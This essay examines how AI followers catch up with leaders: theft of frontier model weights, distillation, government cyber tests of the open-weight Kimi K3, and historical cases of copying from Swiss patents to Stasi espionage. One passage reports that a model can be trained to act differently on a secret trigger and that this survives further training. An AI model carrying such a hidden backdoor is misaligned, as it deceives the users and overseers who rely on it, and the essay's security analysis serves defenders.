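*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of using a copy. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the money spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Besides the weights, a thief would need only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture,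 which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

Having the weights also removes some obstacles to distillation, because someone who runs a model privately can see its full reasoning and the probability it assigns to every token. This access makes on-policy distillation possible if the student is similar enough to the teacher.

A follower that copies a leading model's weights matches that model's abilities, but it doesn't get the training recipe, so it falls behind again when the leader finishes a better model. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the leader in general ability, so one theft would move a follower forward by roughly three months, or more if it learned enough from the copy to improve its own models. It could also gain more by stealing a model that the leader had not yet released, which outsiders can't distil because there is no API to query.

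Running the copy also takes a lot of hardware. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running a single copy takes at least 35 chips. Many universities and government departments could afford that, but a commercial service with millions of users would need far more.

### How well the leaders guard their weights

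RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and defined a security level for each. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professional criminals looking for easy targets, and level 3 should stop organised crime groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of capable states, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which proposes requirements for level 5, describes the attackers at that level as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art.

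The size of a model's weights makes them a little easier to protect. RAND expected terabytes of weights to be easier to monitor than smaller secrets. It also noted that most work with a model doesn't require unrestricted access to the weights, so a company can make staff use interfaces that don't allow copying. But large files can still be stolen. In April 2026, Toner told the Senate that hackers had just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. The weights of a leading model are about the same size.

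OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times in December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need" against a state such as China. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

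Anthropic's own statements still support the main point. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes stronger security for weights, as measured on Anthropic's own scale, beginning with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In its 2026 safety roadmap, Anthropic expected these measures to protect weights well against "most attackers" but would not promise any particular level of protection against future ones. Faisal reports that in August the company said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer was secure against them.

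Reaching the higher levels would slow the companies down. Rosen wants them to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). In its roadmap, Anthropic doubts that isolated networks are feasible within one or two years. But it also thinks its AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, which would make the weights far more valuable to a thief.

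Competition makes this harder. Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped this commitment in 2026, on the grounds that it might fall behind less careful rivals, and now presents RAND's level 4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. It did not weaken its existing protections. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). He said that no security incident prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining could begin in January 2027, about six months before the roadmap's target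 date for a major strengthening of Anthropic's internal systems.

By early December 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed that an outsider had stolen a frontier model's weights. RAND counted one, arguably two, leaks of top models: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both leaked through people the companies had given access to.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, since a state would try to hide it and the victim might not notice. The distillation campaigns are somewhat better evidence, at least about the companies involved, because operators working for Alibaba would hardly have needed to distil Claude through false accounts if they already had its weights. But a Chinese intelligence agency could have stolen a model and kept it from Chinese companies.

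### Stolen trade secrets

The documented thefts from leading American developers involve trade secrets, which help a follower in a different way than weights do. Much of what Linwei Ding took from Google concerned its TPU chips. Toner points out that chip designs are of limited use without an advanced factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of those factories. The intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 learned something about how the company develops its models. As far as anyone has reported, neither case involved model weights.

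For a follower with plenty of chips, a good training method may be worth more than a copied model, because the follower can use it again for the next model. Methods are also harder to guard, and securing the file that holds a model's weights does not stop them from leaking. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study, observe that an insight may be spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal it.

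Their main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few employees know a complete method. Against the most capable states, a company might also need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Such rules would make it harder for researchers to improve each other's ideas through open discussion, so a leader that adopted them could slow its own progress. The companies have started to treat espionage as a serious threat. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

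### What two governments found in Kimi K3

When a developer publishes a model's weights, followers can get them without spying or using false accounts. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, can interpret images and can take in a million tokens at once. Moonshot called it the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class.

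Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking ability and published their first results four days before the deadline for the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The second simulates a company network of about 20 computers and a 32-step attack on it that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

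The Decoder gives the leading American models' average score on ExploitBench, and the other figures come from the institutes.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the two best |

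K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average in the network. But K3 was far behind the leaders, more so than its general ability would suggest. Its average of 17 steps includes the one complete attack. The other nine attempts stopped at about step 15 on average.

The institutes called these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than the estimates for other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a built-in attack route, and the model started with access to it. K3's single success therefore indicates that it can attack small, poorly defended networks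 once it has access.

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal might get more help from K3 than from a much stronger model that refuses.

### Why nobody can take a release back

AISI treats the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It measured the lag at 6–10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 and 4–7 months for those released in mid-2026. AISI warned that the next lag might be different, because two closed models showed unusually large gains in April 2026. K3's results three months later suggest that it had not caught up with them.

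Attacks with open-weight models can also be cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI spent $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices.

Anthropic agrees that released weights are harder to control, but in July 2026 it denied ever asking for a ban on open-weight models. It argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not hinder criminals, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. Its opposition to a ban is more credible than its complaints about distillation, which serve its interests, because a ban would have protected it from cheaper competitors. Anthropic wants governments to test all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. But testing would prevent a dangerous release only if the developer's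 own government enforced the results, and Anthropic accepts that China would have to take part.

The permanence of released weights worries security officials but is valuable to countries without a frontier developer. When the US government restricted Anthropic's best models in June 2026 and the company switched them off worldwide, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one protection against this, along with negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional computing. A country that has downloaded K3 can run it on its own chips, keep its data in the country and adapt the model to its own needs. No foreign government can switch off its copy, and it doesn't have to distil anyone's model or break any terms of use.

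This gives the country control over how it uses AI, but not the ability to make the next model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training leading models grows two to three and a half times a year, and say that two countries have about 90% of the relevant computing power. The supply of new open weights could also stop. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, though they have announced no decision. If the supply did stop, existing copies would keep working but gradually fall behind.

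Sequoia, an American venture capital firm, also warns that having a model's weights doesn't let a user prove the model is safe. Somebody could train a model to behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger, and researchers have found that such behaviour can survive further training. Sequoia has no evidence that any Chinese model contains such a trigger, but considers the risk unacceptable for defence and critical infrastructure.

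### Western developers who learn from Chinese models

Copying now runs from China to the West as well. The American start-up Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently, then began supervised fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor and Nvidia have also built on Chinese open-weight models. Sequoia cites figures in which the share of new open-model adaptations based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. These include hobby projects as well as commercial products, so if most adaptations are small, the figures overstate how much of the industry depends on Qwen.

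The Chinese developers permit all this. Like Thompson, Sequoia objects that American developers can learn from closed American models only indirectly, through Chinese ones. It wants the leading American companies to sell training rights to approved Western developers. As an investor in AI start-ups, it would benefit from such a market.

American open-weight developers have not caught up with Chinese ones, even with access to their weights. In early December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, still had nearly twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights only a month earlier, which left little time to learn from it, but developers could already download several earlier Kimi, Qwen and GLM models.

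## Industrial growth without patents in Switzerland, the Netherlands and India

Developers have had strong Chinese open-weight models to build on for only a year or two, too short a time to show how far a follower can get by copying lawfully. Two European countries allowed inventions to be copied for decades, and both industrialised. The Netherlands had no patent law between 1869 and 1912. Switzerland had none until 1888, and its law did not cover chemistry until 1907.

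The classic study is Eric Schiff's *Industrialization Without National Patents* (1971). Schiff suggested that Switzerland and the Netherlands benefited greatly from adopting foreign technology, according to Moser's *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2003). Schiff treated industrial growth and invention as separate questions because a country can grow quickly on other people's inventions while producing few of its own.

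### Why neither country had patents

*Patent Laws and Innovation* (Moser, 2012) attributes the Dutch abolition of patents to the free-trade movement, whose supporters saw a patent as a restriction on trade, much like a tariff. Dutch inventors lost little from the repeal. Foreigners had received 88.6% of Dutch patents between 1851 and 1865, according to IPBiz's *Of patent twits, Switzerland, and the Netherlands* (2009), so the old law had mostly stopped Dutch manufacturers from using foreign inventions.

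Switzerland had no working patent system to abolish, since its only patent law had lasted from 1801 to 1803. The federal government later needed voters to approve a constitutional amendment before it could pass another, and for a long time few people wanted one. In 1866 the *Gazette de Lausanne* declared that patents were against the general interest of Swiss industry. Chachereau (2022) reports in *Les débuts du système suisse des brevets d'invention (1873-1914)* that this view was widely shared. Swiss firms exported much of what they made, and free use of foreign machines and chemical processes helped them compete.

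### Dyes, margarine and light bulbs

Manufacturers first made synthetic dyes on an industrial scale in 1856. From the 1860s, firms in Basel and Geneva copied the dyes of their French, British and, increasingly, German competitors, who could not sue them in Switzerland. As an indication of the effect on prices, *Corriger ce que le système des brevets peut avoir de trop restrictif* (Chachereau, 2022) reports that in 1860 a kilogram of fuchsine, a purplish-red dye, cost 500 francs in Switzerland and between 1,000 and 1,500 in France.

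Dyers and cloth printers also gained from the copying. Chemical firms employed 0.3% of Swiss workers in the 1880s, compared with 12.7% in textiles, so cheap dyes may have mattered more to the country than the dye makers' profits.

In the Netherlands, the best-known case is margarine, which the French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès patented in France in 1869. He willingly explained how to make it, believing his French patent protected him. Two Dutch butter traders, Jurgens and Van den Bergh, began making margarine in the early 1870s. Accounts differ on whether they paid him. They already sold butter in Britain, and came to supply nearly all the margarine eaten in England.

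The two firms found it harder to copy each other. Van den Bergh developed what Moser calls a "less repulsive" margarine and kept the method secret. By 1905, Jurgens had still not worked out the method, despite analysing the product and trying to get information from Van den Bergh's workers.

Lamp-making spread through the movement of skilled people as well as designs. V.O., a patent firm, describes the lawsuits that began in 1885 between owners of lamp patents in Britain and the United States. The merged companies of Edison and Swan won in England, which pushed many English lighting technicians to seek better opportunities on the continent, where their experience was useful to competitors. Philips, founded in the Netherlands in 1891, needed no licence to make lamps at home.

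Philips did not open its own research laboratory until January 1914, after the Netherlands had restored patents. While negotiating with General Electric over licences, Gerard and Anton Philips had decided that depending on other companies' knowledge was too risky. Van Delft reports in *Patent supplier with stature* that the Dutch patent law of 1912 encouraged them to found the laboratory. This is some evidence that patents promote research, but the brothers were also imitating General Electric, which had its own laboratory, so they might have built one anyway.

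### How patents came back

The Swiss campaign for patents began in earnest in 1877. Watchmakers and embroidery manufacturers wanted them, machine builders were divided, and silk weavers feared that patents would make their machines more expensive. The campaign group Public Eye (2005) combined the objections that Swiss industrialists raised in 1883 into a single text, which compares patents to a swarm of locusts and argues that a great invention draws on so much earlier science that no one person should own it.

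In 1882 Swiss voters rejected the patent amendment to the constitution by 52.5% to 47.5%. Chachereau doubts that they were mainly voting against patents. On the same day they also voted on compulsory vaccination, which only 21.1% supported, and observers thought its unpopularity had reduced support for the patent amendment. But in Glarus, a canton that depended on dyeing and printing cloth, only 13.8% voted for patents.

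To win a second vote, supporters promised to exclude chemistry from the patent law. Johann Heinrich Bühler-Honegger, who ran a textile-machine factory, found a way to do this without naming any industry, by limiting the law to inventions "represented by models", meaning three-dimensional models. This rule covered machines such as looms but excluded dyes, which could not be modelled. Bühler also hoped that it would reduce the number of patents and make their limits clearer to judges. A writer in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* thought that the Swiss law would look like a mermaid among human beings. Voters approved the amendment in 1887 with 77.8% in favour, and parliament passed the law the next year.

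The patent office interpreted the rule generously. Inventors only had to prove that a model existed, and an example of the invention itself counted as one. In 1889 the office refused to patent a loose fibre made from pine needles because it had no regular shape, but a few weeks later it granted a patent on cloth made from such fibre. It still excluded powders and liquids, so the dye makers could keep copying.

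Historians disagree about how much foreign governments influenced the Swiss laws. Penrose's *The Economics of the International Patent System* (1951) emphasises outside pressure. Swiss inventors held many patents abroad, and Switzerland risked losing its membership of the Paris Convention of 1883, whose members gave each other's inventors the same rights as their own. Germany, whose chemical companies were losing business to Swiss copies, also pressed for a stronger law. Chachereau argues that Swiss groups were mainly responsible for the law of 1888, and finds no evidence for Penrose's suggestion that foreigners gave them material help.

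Both could be right, because Chachereau's evidence concerns the first law and the German pressure helped bring about the second. Chemical manufacturers' interests were also changing. By about 1900 some wanted the patent office to accept samples of substances as models, presumably because they now had more inventions of their own to protect.

Swiss voters agreed in 1905 to extend patents to chemistry, and a new law followed in 1907, but it covered only the processes for making chemicals. Switzerland did not grant patents on the substances themselves until 1976, according to Public Eye's *The relationship between patents and development* (2005). In the meantime, a Swiss company could sell another company's drug if it found a different way to make it.

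The Netherlands faced similar complaints from abroad. It had joined the Paris Convention, partly for the treaty's trademark protection, so Dutch inventors could obtain patents in countries whose inventors could obtain none in the Netherlands. French manufacturers were warned not to show their products at Dutch exhibitions. The Dutch restored patents in 1912.

### Measuring invention without counting patents

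Economists often measure invention by counting patents, which is impossible in a country that doesn't grant any. Moser found another record of inventions in the catalogues of two world fairs, held at London's Crystal Palace in 1851 and in Philadelphia in 1876. Exhibitors could show an invention whether or not they had patented it. Committees in each country chose exhibits for their novelty and usefulness and accepted fewer than a third of applicants. International juries then gave prizes to the best.

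Moser classified almost 33,000 exhibits by country and industry, and noted which exhibitors mentioned a patent. The main comparison covers 11,610 exhibits from 12 northern European countries in 1851 and 6,482 from 10 in 1876. Switzerland had no patents in either year. Denmark had almost no patent protection in 1851, and the Netherlands had none in 1876.

| Measure | Country without patents | Average for all countries |
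|---|---|---|
| Exhibits per million people, 1851 | Switzerland 110, Denmark 37 | 55 |
| Exhibits per million people, 1876 | Switzerland 168 | 87 |
| Exhibits that won a prize, 1851 | Switzerland 43% | 35% |
| Exhibits that won a prize, 1876 | Netherlands 86% | 46% |

Even in countries with patent laws, most inventors did not use patents. Only 11% of British exhibits in 1851 were patented, and only 15% of the prize-winning ones. Moser concludes in *Patents and Innovation in Economic History* that a country did not need patent laws to have a high level of innovation.

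The Swiss figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that patents had no effect on the amount of invention. Switzerland might have invented even more with a patent law. Countries with long-lasting patents sent more exhibits, though the difference disappeared when Moser allowed for population and for Britain's advantage as host in 1851. However, all the countries without patents were small, so it is hard to separate the effect of having no patents from the effect of being small. Only four of the 22 national results come from countries without patents, and two of those four are Swiss.

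The exhibits may also include improved versions of foreign inventions, so a country that was good at copying could have done well. The Dutch result dates from only seven years after the Netherlands repealed its patent law, long before Philips made its first lamp. Zorina Khan, an economic historian quoted by IPBiz, was unimpressed by the Dutch record, and foreigners still received 79% of Dutch patents after 1912. But a high foreign share is normal in a small country because most of the world's inventors live elsewhere.

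### Invention moved to where secrets were safe

Moser's more distinctive finding is about what people invented. In a simple model, an invention earns R in its first year. If it has a patent lasting T years, its earnings each year are a fraction d of the previous year's, because it gradually goes out of date. If the inventor relies on secrecy instead, the yearly fraction is s, but the earnings can continue indefinitely. Secrecy pays better when

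R / (1 − s) > R(1 − dᵀ) / (1 − d).

With a 14-year patent, as in Britain, and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 7.7R, so secrecy is better only if s is above 0.87. Without patents, T and the right-hand side are both zero, and inventors do best in fields where secrets last. A recipe that competitors cannot work out might have an s of 0.8 and earn 5R in total, while a machine they can buy and take apart might have an s of 0.3 and earn about 1.4R.

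The exhibits fit this prediction. In 1851, scientific instruments (including watches) made up 27% of Swiss exhibits and 23% of Danish ones, but only 8% of Britain's. British inventors, who could choose whether to patent, patented fewer than 10% of their instruments and of their food products. They patented nearly 40% of their manufacturing machinery in Moser's original count, though a later count put the share at 20%.

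Other records confirm that the secrets were hard to discover. Twelve German experts tried and failed to reconstruct the watch springs of a Swiss exhibitor, F. Lutz. To protect a mechanism they had invented, a group of watchmakers in the Vallée de Joux agreed to take no apprentices, and kept to this from 1823 to 1840. This also kept them from training the next generation, a drawback of secrecy that exhibition counts don't measure.

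Food products made up 11% of Dutch exhibits in 1851, when the Netherlands had patents, and about a third in 1876, after it had repealed its patent law. But food's share also rose in countries with patents, from about 4% to nearly 16%. This was a larger proportional increase, so repeal probably explains only part of the Dutch change.

The Swiss interest in watches may also have had other causes, such as an old craft tradition. Moser answers that watchmaking became a major Swiss industry only in the second quarter of the 19th century, and grew mostly in towns where it was fairly new. This makes the craft tradition a less convincing explanation. But Switzerland had also lacked patents for almost all of the time before then, so their absence can't explain why watchmaking grew when it did. The lack of patents may have helped to keep inventors in the trade once the industry was growing.

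### India's copied medicines

Switzerland later became a strong defender of drug patents, and its trade talks with India once failed over them. India had by then been lawfully copying foreign medicines for decades.

In the 1960s, foreign companies held most of the Indian market for medicines. India's Patents Act of 1970, which took effect in 1972, ended patents on medicines as products. Inventors could still patent a process for making a medicine, but for seven years at most. Since chemists can usually make the same molecule in several ways, an Indian company that found a new process could sell a drug in India while the drug's inventor still had a patent on it in Europe or the United States.

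Indian companies had mostly been turning imported ingredients into tablets and capsules, but they learned to make the active ingredients themselves and then to make them more cheaply. State-owned factories and public laboratories trained many of the chemists, and some of the laboratories developed processes that private companies used. Foreign companies' share of the market fell from about two-thirds in 1970 to about a quarter by 2005. Indian dye makers also benefited because only processes could be patented. ICIS's *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (2008) reports that India and China came to dominate synthetic dye production.

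Medicines became much cheaper, most famously those for HIV. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered the charity Médecins Sans Frontières a combination of three drugs for $350 per patient per year, when the patented versions cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. Patent law was only one reason for India's low prices. The government had also controlled the prices of many medicines since 1970, and Indian companies had low labour costs and many competitors.

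These companies discovered very few new medicines. Most of their research went into manufacturing processes, the kind of invention the law rewarded. The first new drug that an Indian company both discovered and brought to market, Zydus's saroglitazar, received approval in 2013. India had restored patents on medicines in 2005, as World Trade Organization rules required, and several companies had expanded their research in the decade before the deadline. That fits the idea that patents encourage original research, but by then the companies had also earned enough from copied medicines to pay for developing a new drug, which takes many years and a great deal of money.

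### What the successful copiers already had

Many countries gave foreign inventors little protection, including some that had patent laws. In the mid-19th century, the United States charged British inventors $500 for a patent, nearly 17 times what its own citizens paid. German toolmakers copied American machines in the late 19th century and again in the 1920s. Richter and Streb's *Catching Up and Falling Behind* shows that the German authorities helped them by delaying patents for foreigners. However, weak protection did not guarantee success. In 1876 patents lasted only five years in both Denmark and Greece, but by 1914 Denmark was one of Europe's richer countries, while Greece was still one of its poorer ones.

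Much of the difference comes from absorptive capacity, a follower's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, learn it and use it. A company without chemists, for example, can't make a new chemical even if the law allows it to copy one. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who popularised the term in 1990, argued that firms build this ability largely by doing their own research.

Switzerland had this ability before it started copying dyes. Chachereau describes early Swiss industry as a mixture of mechanised cotton spinning and skilled handwork that machines could not yet do, most of it for export. The Swiss won their 1851 prizes five years before the first synthetic dyes went into large-scale production. Chang also describes the Swiss as technologically advanced long before they copied dyes.

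They also had customers abroad and capital to invest. Patents in other countries applied to exports, so a Basel firm that copied a French dye could not freely sell it in France. It needed buyers at home or in countries where the dye wasn't patented. Switzerland also attracted foreign investment and had plenty of water power. ERIH's *On the Industrial History of Switzerland* describes how the country became a leader in electrical equipment through firms such as Brown, Boveri, founded in 1891. Swiss law protected machines by then, so free copying at home can't have been the main reason for that success.

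India's experience suggests that open trade matters less than skill. Its drug companies grew behind high tariffs and limits on foreign ownership, but they had chemists, public laboratories and a very large home market. In 1971 Brazil went further than India and stopped granting patents even on the processes for making medicines. Foreign companies still kept most of the Brazilian market, and local firms continued to import most of their active ingredients. Both countries made copying lawful, but India did more to teach its companies how to make the ingredients and gave them more protection from foreign competitors while they learned.

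## What happened when leading countries tried to hold technology back

Swiss dye makers and Indian drug companies copied inventions that their owners had already disclosed or put on sale. Leading countries have also tried to stop technology from getting out at all, by forbidding skilled people to leave, banning exports and guarding secrets. Technology got past most of these barriers, but followers often took years to make it work, and some never caught up.

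### Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

In 1719 Parliament forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries and set penalties for enticing them. According to a book extract from Grove Atlantic, the government mainly feared losing iron founders and watchmakers. There were few reliable textbooks or journals, so the best way to steal a method was to bribe a workman who knew it.

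The French government did this for decades. Its chief agent was John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings. He collected tools and samples and persuaded experienced English workmen to move to France. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, Parliament responded with further Acts that restricted skilled workers' travel and banned the export of essential tools and machines. From 1774 the export bans covered textile machinery, the most valuable technology of the time.

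Samuel Slater got past Britain's export controls by carrying nothing that customs officers could seize. He had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines, and in 1789 he sailed to New York, hiding his trade. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already owned some spinning machines that local mechanics had copied from Arkwright's, but nobody could make them work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory with the help of local craftsmen, and was spinning cotton by water power before the end of 1790.

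Arkwright had patented his machine in 1769, 21 years before it started work in the United States. The ban may have caused only a little of that delay. Americans were at war with Britain for eight of those years, and *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, the historian David Jeremy's study of the Philadelphia region between 1770 and 1820, found several other influences on the timing. Entrepreneurs there took up British machines selectively, depending on markets and technical limits as well as on governments' efforts to help or hinder them.

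*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) traces the bans from 1780 to 1843 through the records of the Board of Trade. Officials were very ingenious, but the policy became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but kept restrictions on machinery until 1843. Between those dates, a mechanic could legally move to France and build a machine that nobody could ship there from Britain without a licence. Machine makers, supported by free-traders, wanted to sell abroad, while many textile manufacturers wanted to keep the machines from foreign competitors.

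Smuggling was easy too. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on Jeremy's article, says traders loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could insure the illegal shipments. The blogger contrasts Britain's weak customs service with the modern United States, whose export rules many foreign companies obey for fear of penalties. A modern government might therefore enforce a ban much better than Britain could.

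Britain kept its lead for decades despite the leaks. When Parliament lifted the last restrictions, 54 years after Slater sailed, Britain still had the world's largest cotton industry. Its machine makers went on to supply mills worldwide. A follower could copy the machines of 1769, but British engineers had kept improving them.

### German patents in American hands

The United States later used the law to take technology from Germany, whose companies dominated organic chemistry before the First World War. Between 1900 and 1910, German companies received 70% of American patents on synthetic organic compounds. A week before the armistice in November 1918, Congress authorised the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation then offered American companies cheap licences to more than 4,500 chemical patents, and 326 companies licensed 727 of them from 1919 to 1926.

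Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used this episode to test whether access to foreign inventions makes a country more inventive. They divided the affected branches of chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which received at least one licence, and compared how many patents American inventors obtained in fields with and without licences before and after the war. Tariffs and better scientific training helped American chemists in all the fields, so this comparison should remove most of those effects.

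Licensing increased American invention by about 20%. In one estimate, each licensed field gained an extra 0.151 patents a year, compared with an average of 0.619 for all fields between 1919 and 1939. But the full effect took eight or nine years to appear. In the 1930s, licensed fields were producing nearly 60% more patents than they would have without licensing.

American companies chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena checked for this in several ways. French inventors, who couldn't use the licences, didn't patent more in the same fields. Estimates based on the patents available for licensing in each field, rather than the ones companies chose, were broadly similar to the main results.

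Companies took eight or nine years to start inventing at the higher rate. They could have made some German products sooner, although even copying was difficult. During a 1923 court case, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make the gout drug cincophen from a confiscated patent and failed. The German company BASF had left critical details out of its patent on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, and American companies took nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

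Companies seem to have learned much of what the patents left out by working with the inventions. In a separate analysis of the chemical company Du Pont, Moser and Voena found that the licences Du Pont held had about four times as much effect on its inventions as licences held by other companies. If the cause had been a general improvement in American chemistry, who held the licence should have mattered much less.

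Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that after German companies lost control of these patents, invention in Germany rose by 28% in the fields where Americans licensed them. The new competition may have pushed German companies to invent more, although they lost their exclusive rights only in the American market and still had their own know-how.

### What East Germany gained from spying

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist countries, and East Germany used espionage to get around the embargo. The Stasi, its security ministry, had informants in West German companies and universities, many of them mid-ranking engineers. A database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall describes 189,725 items they sent to East Germany between 1970 and 1989, with dates, sources and keywords.

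Economists could therefore measure the gains from copying, which is rarely possible when the copying is secret. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compared these records with each economic sector's productivity, meaning its output from a given amount of labour and capital. East Germany later narrowed its productivity gap with West Germany in the sectors that received more information. Without the espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War.

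Espionage narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany only modestly. An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), put West German productivity in 1989 at 2.89 times East Germany's, so the East was at about 35% of the Western level. Without espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower, or about 30% of the Western level. On these figures, two decades of espionage closed about 5 percentage points of a 70-point gap.

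The earlier version also found that most of the benefit came from items the Stasi had rated "very valuable", fewer than 3% of those it rated. Espionage worked best where East Germany was already fairly advanced. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap to the West, the effect was about six times as large as in the quarter with the second-largest gap, and in the quarter with the largest gap there was no clear effect. East German engineers presumably needed to understand a technology fairly well before they could use stolen information about it.

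East German spies targeted computing and electronics far more than any other sector, but East Germany still fell further behind in it. West German productivity in the sector was 4.8 times as high as East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times as high in 1989. Without espionage, it would have been 6.6 times as high. According to the historian Kristie Macrakis, cited by OODA Loop, East Germany reverse-engineered IBM's 360 mainframe but ran into trouble when it tried to make a 1-megabit memory chip.

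Spying may also have displaced East Germany's own research, since sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Patent counts are imperfect evidence of this, because an engineer working from a stolen design has little to patent. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as concluding that espionage is "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

East Germany's experience shows that espionage can pay for itself many times over without bringing a country close to the technological leader. Its whole foreign intelligence service had an operational budget of about 31 million marks a year in the late 1980s, roughly half of it in West German currency. The Stasi put the annual benefit of its technical information at over 1.5 billion marks. It had good reason to exaggerate, but Glitz and Meyersson's estimate was even higher.

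Recent espionage against American companies seems to have hurt the victims more than it helped China. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) covers 164 publicly disclosed incidents from 1995 to 2024, 80% of which benefited China. Companies that lost secrets had about 40% less revenue within five years than they would have had otherwise, and spent about 40% less on research. Companies that spies targeted unsuccessfully had no such declines, so the theft itself was probably the cause.

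In the affected industries, American exports fell by 60% over ten years, but Chinese exports showed no net increase. Other problems in those industries probably contributed to the American decline, since it was larger than the loss to the victims themselves and most companies in an industry were not victims. Chinese companies may still have benefited by using the secrets to sell more at home.

### Why Germany could copy a battleship and China struggled with a fighter

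*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy over the past 150 years. It compares Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter.

Britain's Dreadnought was faster than earlier battleships and had the firepower of two or three of them. Germany had just over a decade of experience building modern warships, and the head of its navy had held back research on turbines, but it had comparable ships within three to five years. Krupp, the German steelmaker, already knew how to make armour, and its 6-inch plate was about as strong as 8-inch British plate. Germany's chemical industry supplied better propellant for the guns. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British ones.

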